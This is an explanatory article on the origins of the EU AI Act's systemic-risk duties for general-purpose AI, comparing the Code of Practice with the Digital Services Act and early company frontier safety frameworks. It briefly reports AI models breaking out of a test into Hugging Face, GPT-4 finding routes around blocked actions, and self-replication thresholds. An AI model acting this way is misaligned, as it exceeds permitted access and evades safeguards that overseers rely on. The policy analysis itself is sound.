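# Frontier safety frameworks as a second ancestor of EU general-purpose AI obligations

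## What must developers of the most capable AI models do under EU law?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. Much of it concerns AI systems built for a particular purpose, such as screening job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In that chapter, Article 55 places extra duties on providers of the most capable models, meaning the companies that develop them and place them on the EU market. Providers must test these models, assess and mitigate their "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

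Article 55 sets out these duties in a few lines. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice spells them out, and companies that sign it commit to writing a long policy on how they manage severe risks, then a detailed report on each model. Article 55 mentions neither document, but both resemble the policies on catastrophic risk that AI developers began to write for themselves in 2023, under titles such as "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework". The term "systemic risk" has a different history, since the EU had already used it for very large online platforms in the Digital Services Act.

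### Which models count

Under the definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can go into many different downstream systems. The definition excludes models that a developer is still using only for research or prototyping. The category starts at about 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) of training compute, according to an explainer on the Code by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025). Every provider in this category must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

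Only some of these models carry systemic risk as the Act defines it. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 3(65) then defines a systemic risk, in the wording given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, and it must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This list of harms is very wide, but the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" seems to exclude any risk that a much weaker model would pose just as well.

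The European Commission's *Article 51* summarises the two ways a model can enter the category under that article. A model qualifies if technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria for designation, which include the model's benchmark results, autonomy, available tools and number of users. According to Mishcon de Reya's edition of the annex, a model counts as having high market impact through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

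For most providers, a simpler rule settles the question. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This makes compute a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. The law links capability to risk deliberately, because systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* puts it. Using compute to estimate capability is a convenience, and a provider can challenge the result. To do so, it must demonstrate from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk despite its compute, under Commission guidelines of July 2025 described in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

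The 10²⁵ threshold fits the definition awkwardly because it stays fixed while the meaning of "most advanced" changes every few months. CSET's examples of models above the threshold in July 2025 included GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, neither of which is near the frontier in late 2026. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said they had written it for about 5 to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold, give providers a fast way to contest the presumption, or consider measures other than compute.

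### The four duties

Article 55(1) sets out the provider's duties in four points. Under point (a), the provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art" (Springlex, *Article 55*), including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Point (b), the broadest, requires the provider to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, release or use. Under point (c), it must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities. Point (d) requires adequate cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure.

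These obligations are real, but they give a compliance officer little to work with. They do not specify how much mitigation is enough, whether a company must hold back a model it cannot make safe, or who decides whether a model is safe. CSET called the Act "relatively vague" on how providers should carry out their duties, citing "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" as an example.

### The Code of Practice

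The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is the EU's answer to that vagueness. It has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few that are subject to Article 55. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter alone. Meta refused to sign. (A later EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, is a different document with many more signatories.)

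In the Safety and Security chapter, each signatory makes ten commitments:

1. It writes, applies and updates a Safety and Security Framework (the "EU Framework"), an overall policy on how it keeps systemic risks acceptable.
2. It identifies the systemic risks of each model, always including four that the Code names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.
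3. It analyses each risk by gathering information, testing the model, working through how harm could come about, estimating probability and severity, and watching the model after release.
4. It sets criteria for when a risk is acceptable, and goes ahead with a model only if the model meets them.
5. It puts safety measures in place, such as filters on inputs and outputs or gradual access, that can withstand deliberate attempts to get round them.
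6. It protects the model against theft and unauthorised access, unless a more capable model is already free for anyone to download.
7. It gives the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report (the "Model Report") that justifies the decision to release the model.
8. It decides who in the company oversees, manages, monitors and checks the handling of systemic risk, and gives those people the resources they need.
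9. It reports serious incidents by fixed deadlines, from two days for a grave disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for serious harm to someone's health.
10. It keeps further records for the AI Office and, where necessary, publishes summaries of its EU Framework and Model Reports.

Some of this repeats the Act. Commitment 9 follows point (c) of Article 55(1) almost phrase by phrase, then adds deadlines, and commitment 6 repeats the phrase "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" from point (d). Commitments 2, 3 and 5 can be read as detailed explanations of "evaluate", "assess" and "mitigate".

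The rest is harder to derive from Article 55, which does not require a provider to keep a standing risk policy, write down its own criteria for acceptable risk, send the regulator a justification for each release or spread responsibility for risk across its management. Article 56(2)(d) does allow codes of practice to cover the procedures for managing systemic risk and their documentation, in proportion to the risk. But it does not specify what the procedures and documents should look like, so the drafters had to find a design elsewhere.

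### What signing is worth

Signing the Code is voluntary. *Article 55* imposes the same duties on providers that don't sign, and requires them to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" unless they comply with a European harmonised standard. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

Adherence to the Code is still not conclusive evidence of compliance. Under Article 55(2), a "presumption of conformity" comes from following harmonised standards, so CSET's July 2025 explainer is misleading when it says that the Code offers this presumption, meaning that regulators would take adherence as proof. EU legislators have since largely settled the point in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its recital 41 describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and denies them the presumption. The AI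 Office could therefore find, at least in principle, that a signatory had followed the Code and still broken the law. The explainer is more reliable in observing that even a company that refuses to sign can read the Code as a signal of the depth and rigour that the regulator expects.

The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change Articles 3(64), 3(65), 51 and 55, including the 10²⁵ threshold, but it did replace Article 56(6). Previously, the Commission could approve a code through a formal legal act and give it general validity across the EU. Now it assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and publishes the result. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, had already confirmed the Code of Practice as adequate before this change. Article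 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code, although the approval procedure has gone. Recital 41 refers providers to Article 54(2), which is about authorised representatives and is presumably a mistake for Article 55(2).

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, a little over three weeks after the Code appeared, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents (Article 91), evaluate models (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained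 that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

### Two possible ancestors

According to one account, the EU regime has two ancestors. On this view, platform law supplied the legal idea that a company must assess and reduce the systemic risks of its own service under the Commission's supervision. The developers' voluntary policies ("company frameworks") supplied the practical measures, namely a standing risk policy, levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger safeguards, and a published report on each new model.

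Existing descriptions of the Code differ on how closely it follows company practice. The Commission presents the Safety and Security chapter as a set of "concrete state-of-the-art practices", which suggests that the drafters wrote down what careful companies were already doing. CSET thought that it went "far beyond current industry practices". It cited reviews in which almost no company had defined an acceptable level of risk, and fewer than half reported substantive tests for capabilities linked to dangers such as bioterrorism. Both descriptions could be true, because drafters can borrow the form of a company's policy and require much more than the company did. If so, matching headings prove little, and the comparison has to cover individual provisions.

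Three kinds of evidence would suggest that the EU obligations descend from company frameworks: shared wording or structure, acknowledgement of the frameworks as a source by people who took part in the drafting, and a documented route, such as a drafter who had worked on company frameworks or a developer's written submission that later appears in the text. Each is weak evidence alone, because phrases can coincide, participants may have reasons to overstate or understate industry's influence, and a route shows only that an idea could have reached the drafters. The chairs counted nine months from their appointment to the final text of July 2025, so work began around October 2024. A company framework from before then can be an ancestor. Companies could read the drafts and adjust their policies to fit, so a later framework may have borrowed from the drafts instead.

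Another possible explanation for the similarity is that the Code and the company frameworks both drew on older risk management practice. Banks, engineers and safety regulators were identifying, analysing, judging and reducing risks long before anyone built a large language model, and general standards such as ISO 31000 describe these steps in much the same order as the Code. If the Code and the frameworks both drew on that practice, their similarity is not evidence that one came from the other.

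We can separate these explanations by looking for features that the Code shares with company frameworks but that ordinary risk management lacks. Commitment 4 may contain one. The Act defines risk in the usual way, as the probability of harm combined with its severity (Article 3(2), in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Yet the Code has signatories sort risks into "systemic risk tiers", which they must define in terms of what the model can do, and describe the safeguards they would need once a model reaches each tier. The Act's own emphasis on high-impact capabilities might explain part of this, but it does not obviously explain a series of capability levels with safeguards attached to each.

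## What did the Digital Services Act contribute?

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, became law about a year before AI developers began to publish their safety frameworks. It governs services that carry other people's content, such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Articles 33 to 43 put extra duties on the largest of them "to manage systemic risks". People who call platform law an ancestor of the AI Act's rules for the most capable models have these articles in mind.

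### How the platform regime works

Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission designates a platform or search engine as very large when it averages at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. It can do so even if the company fails to report its user numbers. The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the Commission lifts the designation if the service spends a full year below the threshold. The Commission does not assess at this stage whether the service is dangerous, so a harmful forum with 5 million users avoids the extra duties that apply to a low-risk marketplace with 50 million.

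Article 34 then requires the company to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of its service. The DSA never defines "systemic risk". Instead it lists four groups of risk that every assessment must include:

1. the spread of illegal content;
2. negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child;
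3. negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
4. negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being.

The company repeats the assessment at least once a year, and before it launches a feature likely to have "a critical impact" on these risks. It has to consider how severe and probable each risk is, and how the company's recommender systems, content moderation, terms of use, advertising and data practices affect that risk.

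Once the company has found a risk, Article 35 requires it to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, paying particular attention to how they affect fundamental rights. Deleting every political post, for example, would reduce disinformation but would also restrict free expression. The article gives eleven examples of measures, from changing the recommender system to verifying users' ages, and leaves the choice to the company. Each year a board of national regulators reports on the most common risks and the best ways of reducing them, so that good practice can accumulate. The board's second report, published on 1 July 2026, has a section on the protection of minors (European Board for Digital Services, 2026).

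Under Article 37, the company pays an outside organisation to audit its compliance at least once a year. The auditor cannot have sold the company non-audit services related to the matters being audited in the previous twelve months, cannot audit it for more than ten years in a row and cannot take a fee that depends on the result. It gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the company has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't.

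Article 41 requires a compliance function that is independent of the company's operations. Its head reports directly to the company's management body, and the company cannot remove this person without that body's approval. Every year, the management body must review and approve the company's policies for "taking up, managing, monitoring and mitigating" the risks that the company has found under Article 34. The EU's 2013 directive on banks had already used almost the same wording for the risks that a bank takes on.

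Under Article 42, the company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, along with its response, the results of its risk assessment and its mitigation measures. It can remove confidential or security-sensitive passages from the public version, but the Commission receives the full text.

Finally, Article 45 lets the Commission invite companies, public authorities and civil society groups to draw up a code of conduct when a significant systemic risk affects several very large platforms. The code includes commitments, performance indicators and regular reporting. Joining is voluntary, but the yearly audit covers any commitments a company has made under a code.

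### The two laws side by side

Article 55(1)(b) of the AI Act, which requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", reads like a short summary of Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA.

| | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | 45 million monthly users in the EU, then designation | High-impact capabilities (presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP), or designation |
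| Core duty | "Identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks, then mitigate them | "Assess and mitigate" systemic risks |
| Where the risk stems from | Design, functioning or use of the service | Development, placing on the market or use of the model |
| Harms | Four groups in Article 34 | Definition in Article 3(65), examples in recital 110 |
| Supervisor | The Commission | The Commission, through its AI Office |
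| Where the detail comes from | Codes of conduct and Commission guidelines | Codes of practice, and later harmonised standards |

The clearest evidence of copying is in the provisions on codes. As adopted in 2024, Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act has the AI Office "encourage and facilitate the drawing up of codes of practice at Union level", to "contribute to the proper application of this Regulation". Article 45 of the DSA has nearly the same sentence about codes of conduct. Under both articles, codes should "clearly set out their specific objectives", use key performance indicators and take "due account of the needs and interests of all interested parties". Both also require reporting to allow for "differences in size and capacity" between participants. The whole sequence is too close for coincidence, so whoever drafted Article 56 was working from Article 45. The opening words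 alone would be weak evidence, because the EU's 2016 data protection law has similar ones.

However, the AI Act's codes serve a different purpose from the DSA's. In *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an early legal analysis of the deal behind these provisions, Kutterer (2024) points out that codes under the DSA are tools for reducing risk, while a company can use a code under data protection law to demonstrate compliance. The AI Act's codes have this second function, so its drafters seem to have taken the text from platform law and the function from data protection law.

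The AI Act also shares shorter phrases with the DSA. A DSA risk assessment must consider the "severity and probability" of the risks, and Article 56(2)(d) of the AI Act uses the same phrase. Article 34 of the DSA covers "actual or foreseeable negative effects", and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". Recital 110 of the AI Act gives examples of systemic risk that range from major accidents to "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content". The last example is a concern of platform regulation, and an unexpected one under a definition about the most advanced capabilities.

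Recital 118 goes further and names the DSA. When a very large platform builds a model into its service, the DSA's risk management rules apply, and the "corresponding obligations" of the AI Act count as fulfilled unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. The legislators evidently thought risk management under the two laws was similar enough for one to substitute for the other. Kutterer has doubts about this because the platform may not have developed the model, the model may not have high-impact capabilities, and risks that the DSA covers may also arise from smaller models outside the AI Act's top tier.

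The special tier for a few large actors and the Commission's central role are harder to trace to the DSA. Kutterer thinks the structure "now follows the approach taken in the DSA", with general duties for everyone and heavier ones for a small group. That is plausible, but the EU also singles out the biggest banks for central supervision, and the negotiators had their own reasons to want tiers.

A good deal of the DSA regime has no counterpart in Article 55:

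- Article 55 requires no independent audit, and recital 114 mentions only "internal or independent external testing" where appropriate.
- It requires no compliance officer, though recital 114 suggests "accountability and governance processes".
- It does not make providers publish their risk assessments, and it protects what they give the regulator with confidentiality rules.
- It gives outsiders no right to data, whereas Article 40 of the DSA opens platform data to vetted researchers who study systemic risks.
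- It does not tell providers to consider how their safety measures affect fundamental rights.
- It sets no yearly cycle, and recital 114 speaks instead of assessing risks "continuously" and evaluating a model before its first release.

The AI Act also replaced the number of users with capability as the main trigger, although wide reach can still lead the Commission to designate a model. A provider can contest its model's classification before the Commission, whereas a platform has to go to court to dispute its designation. Kutterer compares this right of rebuttal to one in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for "gatekeeper" platforms. The threshold of 10,000 business users in the AI Act's Annex XIII probably comes from that law too, since the gatekeeper test uses the same number.

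Some of the missing pieces return in the Code of Practice. Signatories assign responsibility for systemic risk within the company (commitment 8) and, where necessary, publish summaries of their EU Framework and Model Reports (commitment 10). The idea of a standing risk policy approved at the top of the company need not have come from AI developers' frameworks, because Article 41 of the DSA already required one of every very large platform. Early on, the Code's drafters counted EU codes, such as the one on disinformation, among their influences, but the corresponding sentence in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* omits those codes and lists "industry best practice".

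### How "systemic risk" entered the AI Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no such category. It regulated AI by use, and suppliers of pre-trained models were expected only to cooperate with the companies that built on them. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, days after ChatGPT launched. According to Kutterer, that position extended some requirements for high-risk uses to general-purpose AI, but a developer could avoid them by excluding high-risk uses in its usage policy.

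The European Parliament went much further on 14 June 2023. Its text covered every "foundation model", then the usual term for what the AI Act now calls a general-purpose AI model. Developers would have had to identify and reduce the harm they could foresee their models doing to democracy and the rule of law, to the environment, and to people's rights, health and safety. They would also have had to involve independent experts and document the risks they could not remove. These duties cover most of what Article 55(1)(b) now requires. Parliament had therefore proposed that developers manage the risks of their own models before the negotiators created a special tier for that duty. Parliament's list of risks overlaps with Article 34 of the DSA, but EU legislators invoke rights and democracy so often that the overlap is little evidence of the DSA's influence.

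The tiers came in the autumn, when Parliament, Council and Commission were trying to reconcile their positions. On 2 and 3 October the Commission orally suggested "a two-tier compromise solution", according to *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023), by the think tank Open Future. Foundation models would follow good practice in areas such as documentation and testing, and some would face further duties such as evaluation or outside audits. Open Future noted that the suggestion resembled its own July proposal, so the DSA is not the only possible source for the tiers. Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, then circulated a version with three tiers. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) describes transparency requirements for all foundation models, additional ones for "very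 capable" models, and a further set of rules for general-purpose systems "at scale".

After a negotiating session on 24 October, an agreement on tiers seemed close. Parliament had given up its plan for uniform rules on all foundation models (Taylor Wessing, 2023). On 7 November the presidency proposed giving the Commission exclusive powers to investigate and enforce certain duties, and adding adversarial evaluations for "high-impact" models, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). By early November, negotiators were therefore considering both central supervision and a top tier, with labels for that tier that described what models could do.

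Then France, Germany and Italy objected. In a joint paper of 18 November, which Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* summarises, they argued that the risks lie in applications of AI and not in the technology itself. They wanted a code of conduct, at first without sanctions, in place of rules in the law. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) quotes their name for this, "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", although "mandatory" is an odd word for a code with no initial sanctions. In October, Google (2023) had similarly asked for the Act to state the objective and leave risk assessment, evaluations and mitigation to "voluntary codes or similar fora". On 1 December Stanford CRFM (2023), a university centre for research on foundation models, described the talks as stalled, with the Commission and the presidency supporting two tiers and the three governments insisting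 on minimal requirements.

The negotiators reached a deal on 8–9 December. It kept binding duties for both tiers and let providers use codes of practice to show compliance. This looks like a bargain between a Parliament that wanted duties in the law and three governments that wanted a code. If so, the demand for a code came from national governments and industry, and the DSA supplied a ready-made clause.

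The term "systemic risk" appears in a compromise text that the presidency distributed on 7 December and that later leaked. Kutterer, whose analysis is based on the leaked text, describes the agreement as drawing on elements of the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, and as guided partly by Commission proposals that were not public. The Commission enforces the DSA, so it may well have brought the term from there into the negotiations, but the evidence for this is circumstantial. Kutterer suggests only that time pressure, the debate about existential risk and similarities to the DSA's systemic risks "likely played a role" in shaping the result.

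The compute threshold came from elsewhere. Kutterer reports that the negotiators considered values between 10²¹ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and points to a July 2023 paper on frontier models that had suggested 10²⁶ as a simple marker for dangerous capabilities. The December agreement therefore combined a term from platform law with a test from AI risk research, well before anyone began drafting the Code.

### Do the two laws mean the same thing by "systemic risk"?

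Some legal scholars group the two laws together. Palumbo's *Systemic risk management as an emerging regulatory approach in EU digital legislation* (2026) describes the obligations in both as one distinctive way of regulating, which blends public and private governance. The argument for this view is that both laws require a company to assess the harm its own product might do to society, choose its own remedies and answer to the Commission.

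CMPF, a media pluralism centre at the European University Institute, contrasts how the DSA and the AI Act treat systemic risk. In its analysis, the DSA leaves the term undefined but ties it to media diversity and public discourse, so the concept can be used to question how platforms work. The AI Act defines the term technically and places its duties on developers, so that they "remain largely detached from the downstream effects of content dissemination".

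CMPF seems right about the concept, but Palumbo's comparison can still hold for the procedure. Whether a risk is systemic depends largely on the number of users under the DSA, and mainly on what the model can do under the AI Act. If someone uses a small, old model to flood a social network with false election news, the network may well face a systemic risk under the DSA, but the model's developer probably has no corresponding duty under Article 55 of the AI Act. A new model that could help a novice build a biological weapon might pose a systemic risk under the AI Act even with only a few hundred users.

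Kutterer worries that tying risks to advanced capabilities could leave very little in the category. GPT-4's system card, OpenAI's report on the model's risks and safeguards, covered dangers from bias to weapons proliferation, but smaller predecessors had already shown most of them. One newly observed risk was that, when users connected GPT-4 to other systems, it could find dangerous alternatives to what its own safeguards blocked. If "specific to" advanced capabilities means "new with" them, a risk could drop out of the category because earlier models posed it too.

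Systemic risk also has an older meaning in finance, where it is roughly the danger that one failure will spread through the whole system. The AI Act is closer to this meaning than to platform law when Recital 110 mentions a "chain reaction" that could affect an entire city, since Article 34 of the DSA contains nothing similar.

### Judging a model before its release

By the time a very large platform writes its first assessment, it has tens of millions of users and can count how many people saw a post and how many complained. Kutterer describes a method that relies on such data, from a 2023 study of Russian disinformation that the Commission published. The study rated how dangerous a piece of content was in its context, then measured the size of the audience it reached or how intensely it reached them. The more dangerous the content, the smaller the audience at which the risk became systemic.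 Kutterer does not think this measure can transfer directly to AI models, whose output is not public in the way a platform post is. An unreleased model has no audience. The DSA does require platforms to assess critical new features before launch, but even then the company already knows its service and its users.

Article 55 requires a provider to find out what a new model would let people do that they could not do before, and what it might do that nobody intended. The provider therefore needs tests for each kind of danger, a judgement about which results are alarming, and a plan for responding to them. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA help with none of this. In January 2024, Kutterer found "no common methodology to define systemic risk" and asked who would define the link between a model's capabilities and its risks. The possible answers included two documents that AI developers had just published,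 OpenAI's preparedness framework and Anthropic's responsible scaling policy.

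## What did developers' own safety policies contain before the EU code was drafted?

The two documents that Kutterer pointed to came out in the last months of 2023, and Google DeepMind published a third in May 2024. These first versions all predate work on the Code, which began in autumn 2024. All three companies have since rewritten them.

### The if-then idea

These company frameworks all rest on a conditional promise. A developer names an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests its models for that ability, and promises stronger safeguards if the ability appears. It also promises to hold the model back or stop training it if the safeguards aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, calls such promises "if-then commitments" in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

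METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) called for each developer to state which test results would make it unsafe to continue, what protections the developer needed, how it would detect early signs of danger, what it would do if a model exceeded the limits, and how outsiders could check that it had kept its commitments.

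METR gave the example of a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. Its developer would have to make sure that no user could get this help and that nobody could steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A thief could run the model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. If the developer couldn't prevent misuse, it would have to keep everyone, including its own staff, from using the model. If it couldn't prevent theft, it would have to protect the weights as well as it could and stop developing models with such abilities until its security improved.

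People can accept a conditional promise without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Someone who expects dangerous models next year will expect the safeguards next year, while someone who thinks such models will never arrive will think the promise requires little more than some testing. METR made this argument but added that it works only if the tests are accurate.

Accurate tests are hard to design. The ideal experiment, according to the Carnegie Endowment, would give untrained people time, money and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment. Developers could use harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but in 2024 they mostly relied on much easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these questions probably can't do the hard task either, but developers learn much less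 when a model does well, because answering questions is not the same as guiding someone through months of practical work.

METR didn't think voluntary promises would be enough. It described them as a "testbed" for later regulation. Developers would work out the practical details, and regulators could then draw on their practices and hire their staff. METR also expected outsiders to want higher standards than developers had set for themselves. If the EU's rules do descend from company frameworks, that is roughly what METR had hoped for.

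### Safety levels and a promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's proposal. Anthropic thanked METR, under its old name, for "substantial advice", and wrote that its commitments followed the spirit of a framework that METR and the researcher Paul Christiano were developing. It also mentioned emerging government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US, which suggests that ideas did not pass only from companies to governments.

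Anthropic's policy covered only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 was for models that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for the leading models of the day, including Claude 2, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were not yet much use to an attacker. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model.

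Each level required containment measures to protect the weights and deployment measures to govern use of the model, including use inside the company. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic needed security good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the weights and a state could do so only at significant expense. Before deploying one, it had to have leading experts attack the model with its safeguards on, probably for many dozens of hours per subject. It could deploy the model only if the experts failed to get help that would significantly enable a catastrophe.

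The idea of matching precautions to levels of danger is older than AI policy, and Anthropic borrowed it from biosafety. However, biosafety levels apply to known pathogens, while ASL-3 described models that nobody had yet built, so Anthropic needed a way to tell when it was about to build one.

Anthropic promised to test for the next level's abilities whenever a model's "effective compute" grew fourfold, even during training. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computing a model would have needed without any improvements in training methods, so it reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. Anthropic also promised to test every three months to catch gains from better tools and from fine-tuning (further training after the main run).

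The tests had a sixfold safety buffer, so if a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the tests should give a warning from 100 units upward. In the worst case, a model is just below 100 units at one test and triggers no warning, but the next test comes before it reaches 400. That leaves room for training to continue during testing. If the buffer had been smaller than the interval between tests, a model could have become dangerous without any warning.

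The arithmetic works, but it depends on testers being able to recognise a model that is a factor of six away from danger. Anthropic conceded that nobody could put a firm upper limit on the abilities of even an existing model. Its thresholds varied widely in precision. For autonomy, it listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. One required the model to tamper with an open-source language model so that it insulted anyone who asked about its birthday. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. For biological weapons, Anthropic gave no figures, only a plan to work out the threats and tests with biosecurity experts.

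If a test gave a warning and the containment measures weren't ready, Anthropic had to pause training and find out whether the alarm was false. If it was, the company could write better tests and resume; otherwise, training had to wait until the next level's containment measures were in place. If a model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to British government proposals, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

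### Risk before and after safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of 18 December 2023 divided catastrophic risk into four "tracked" categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Each category had its own scale of low, medium, high and critical, so a model could be rated high for cybersecurity and low for the other three. OpenAI reasoned that abilities improve at different rates in different fields, and that separate scales would let it choose more targeted safeguards.

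A model received two scores in each category. For the pre-mitigation score, OpenAI would look for the worst case by testing the model without safeguards, after fine-tuning it for the misuse in question. For the post-mitigation score, it would run the same tests on the version with safeguards, again looking for the worst case. The pre-mitigation score determined how closely OpenAI had to guard the weights, which makes sense because a thief could remove the safeguards. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or below, and develop it further only if that score was high or below.

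OpenAI could still release a model that scored high before mitigation. In one of its examples, a new model scores high for persuasion, the company adds safeguards that lower the score to medium, an outside auditor confirms this, and the model is ready for release. OpenAI also counted limiting access to trusted users as a possible safeguard. Before developing a model at critical any further, it needed safeguards that lowered the score to high and dependable evidence that the model would not start critical-level tasks without explicit instructions. It could continue work to make the model safer in the meantime.

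OpenAI planned to run its tests before, during and after training, and whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. A forecast alone could trigger the limits. If new evidence suggested that a model in training would reach the critical risk level for cybersecurity within six months, OpenAI would stop training it until safeguards were in place.

The levels had fuller definitions than Anthropic's, but OpenAI admitted they were "speculative". Its sample scorecard listed tests that might count as evidence, with "X%" in place of most results. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version, welcomed the policy as better than expected. It also called the policy very vague in places and its critical thresholds too high, and warned that everything depended on OpenAI honouring the policy's spirit.

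### Early warnings and a choice of safeguards

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists its influences in a footnote: METR's proposal, the Anthropic and OpenAI policies, and a British government paper on safety processes for frontier AI. Developers were therefore borrowing from one another, and from a government, before the EU began drafting. The agreement between the three companies' policies is less significant than it would be if each company had arrived at the same design independently.

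Google DeepMind built its framework around "Critical Capability Levels". To define each level, it identified the main ways a model could cause severe harm in a field, then worked out the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause it. The first version had seven levels across autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. A model would reach one level if it enabled an amateur to carry out severe cyberattacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure, and another if it could greatly speed up AI research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress.

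Google DeepMind's "early warning evaluations" were meant to alert the company before a model reached any of these levels. It aimed to run them for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. A model was supposed to trigger them while it was still at least one such interval away from a dangerous level, so the minimum buffer was the same size as the testing interval. In the earlier example, a model just under 100 units at one test could be just under 600 at the next. The buffer is still enough on paper, but it leaves no room for a late test or an underestimated model.

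After a warning, Google DeepMind would write a response plan and choose safeguards from two scales. The security scale had five levels, from ordinary industry practice to model weights that people generally could not access. The deployment scale had four, from standard safety training and filters to near-certainty that nobody could reach the dangerous ability. The company called achieving that highest level an open research problem. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would pause deployment or development, or "implement additional protocols" such as more precise tests, to prevent any model from reaching a critical level unprotected.

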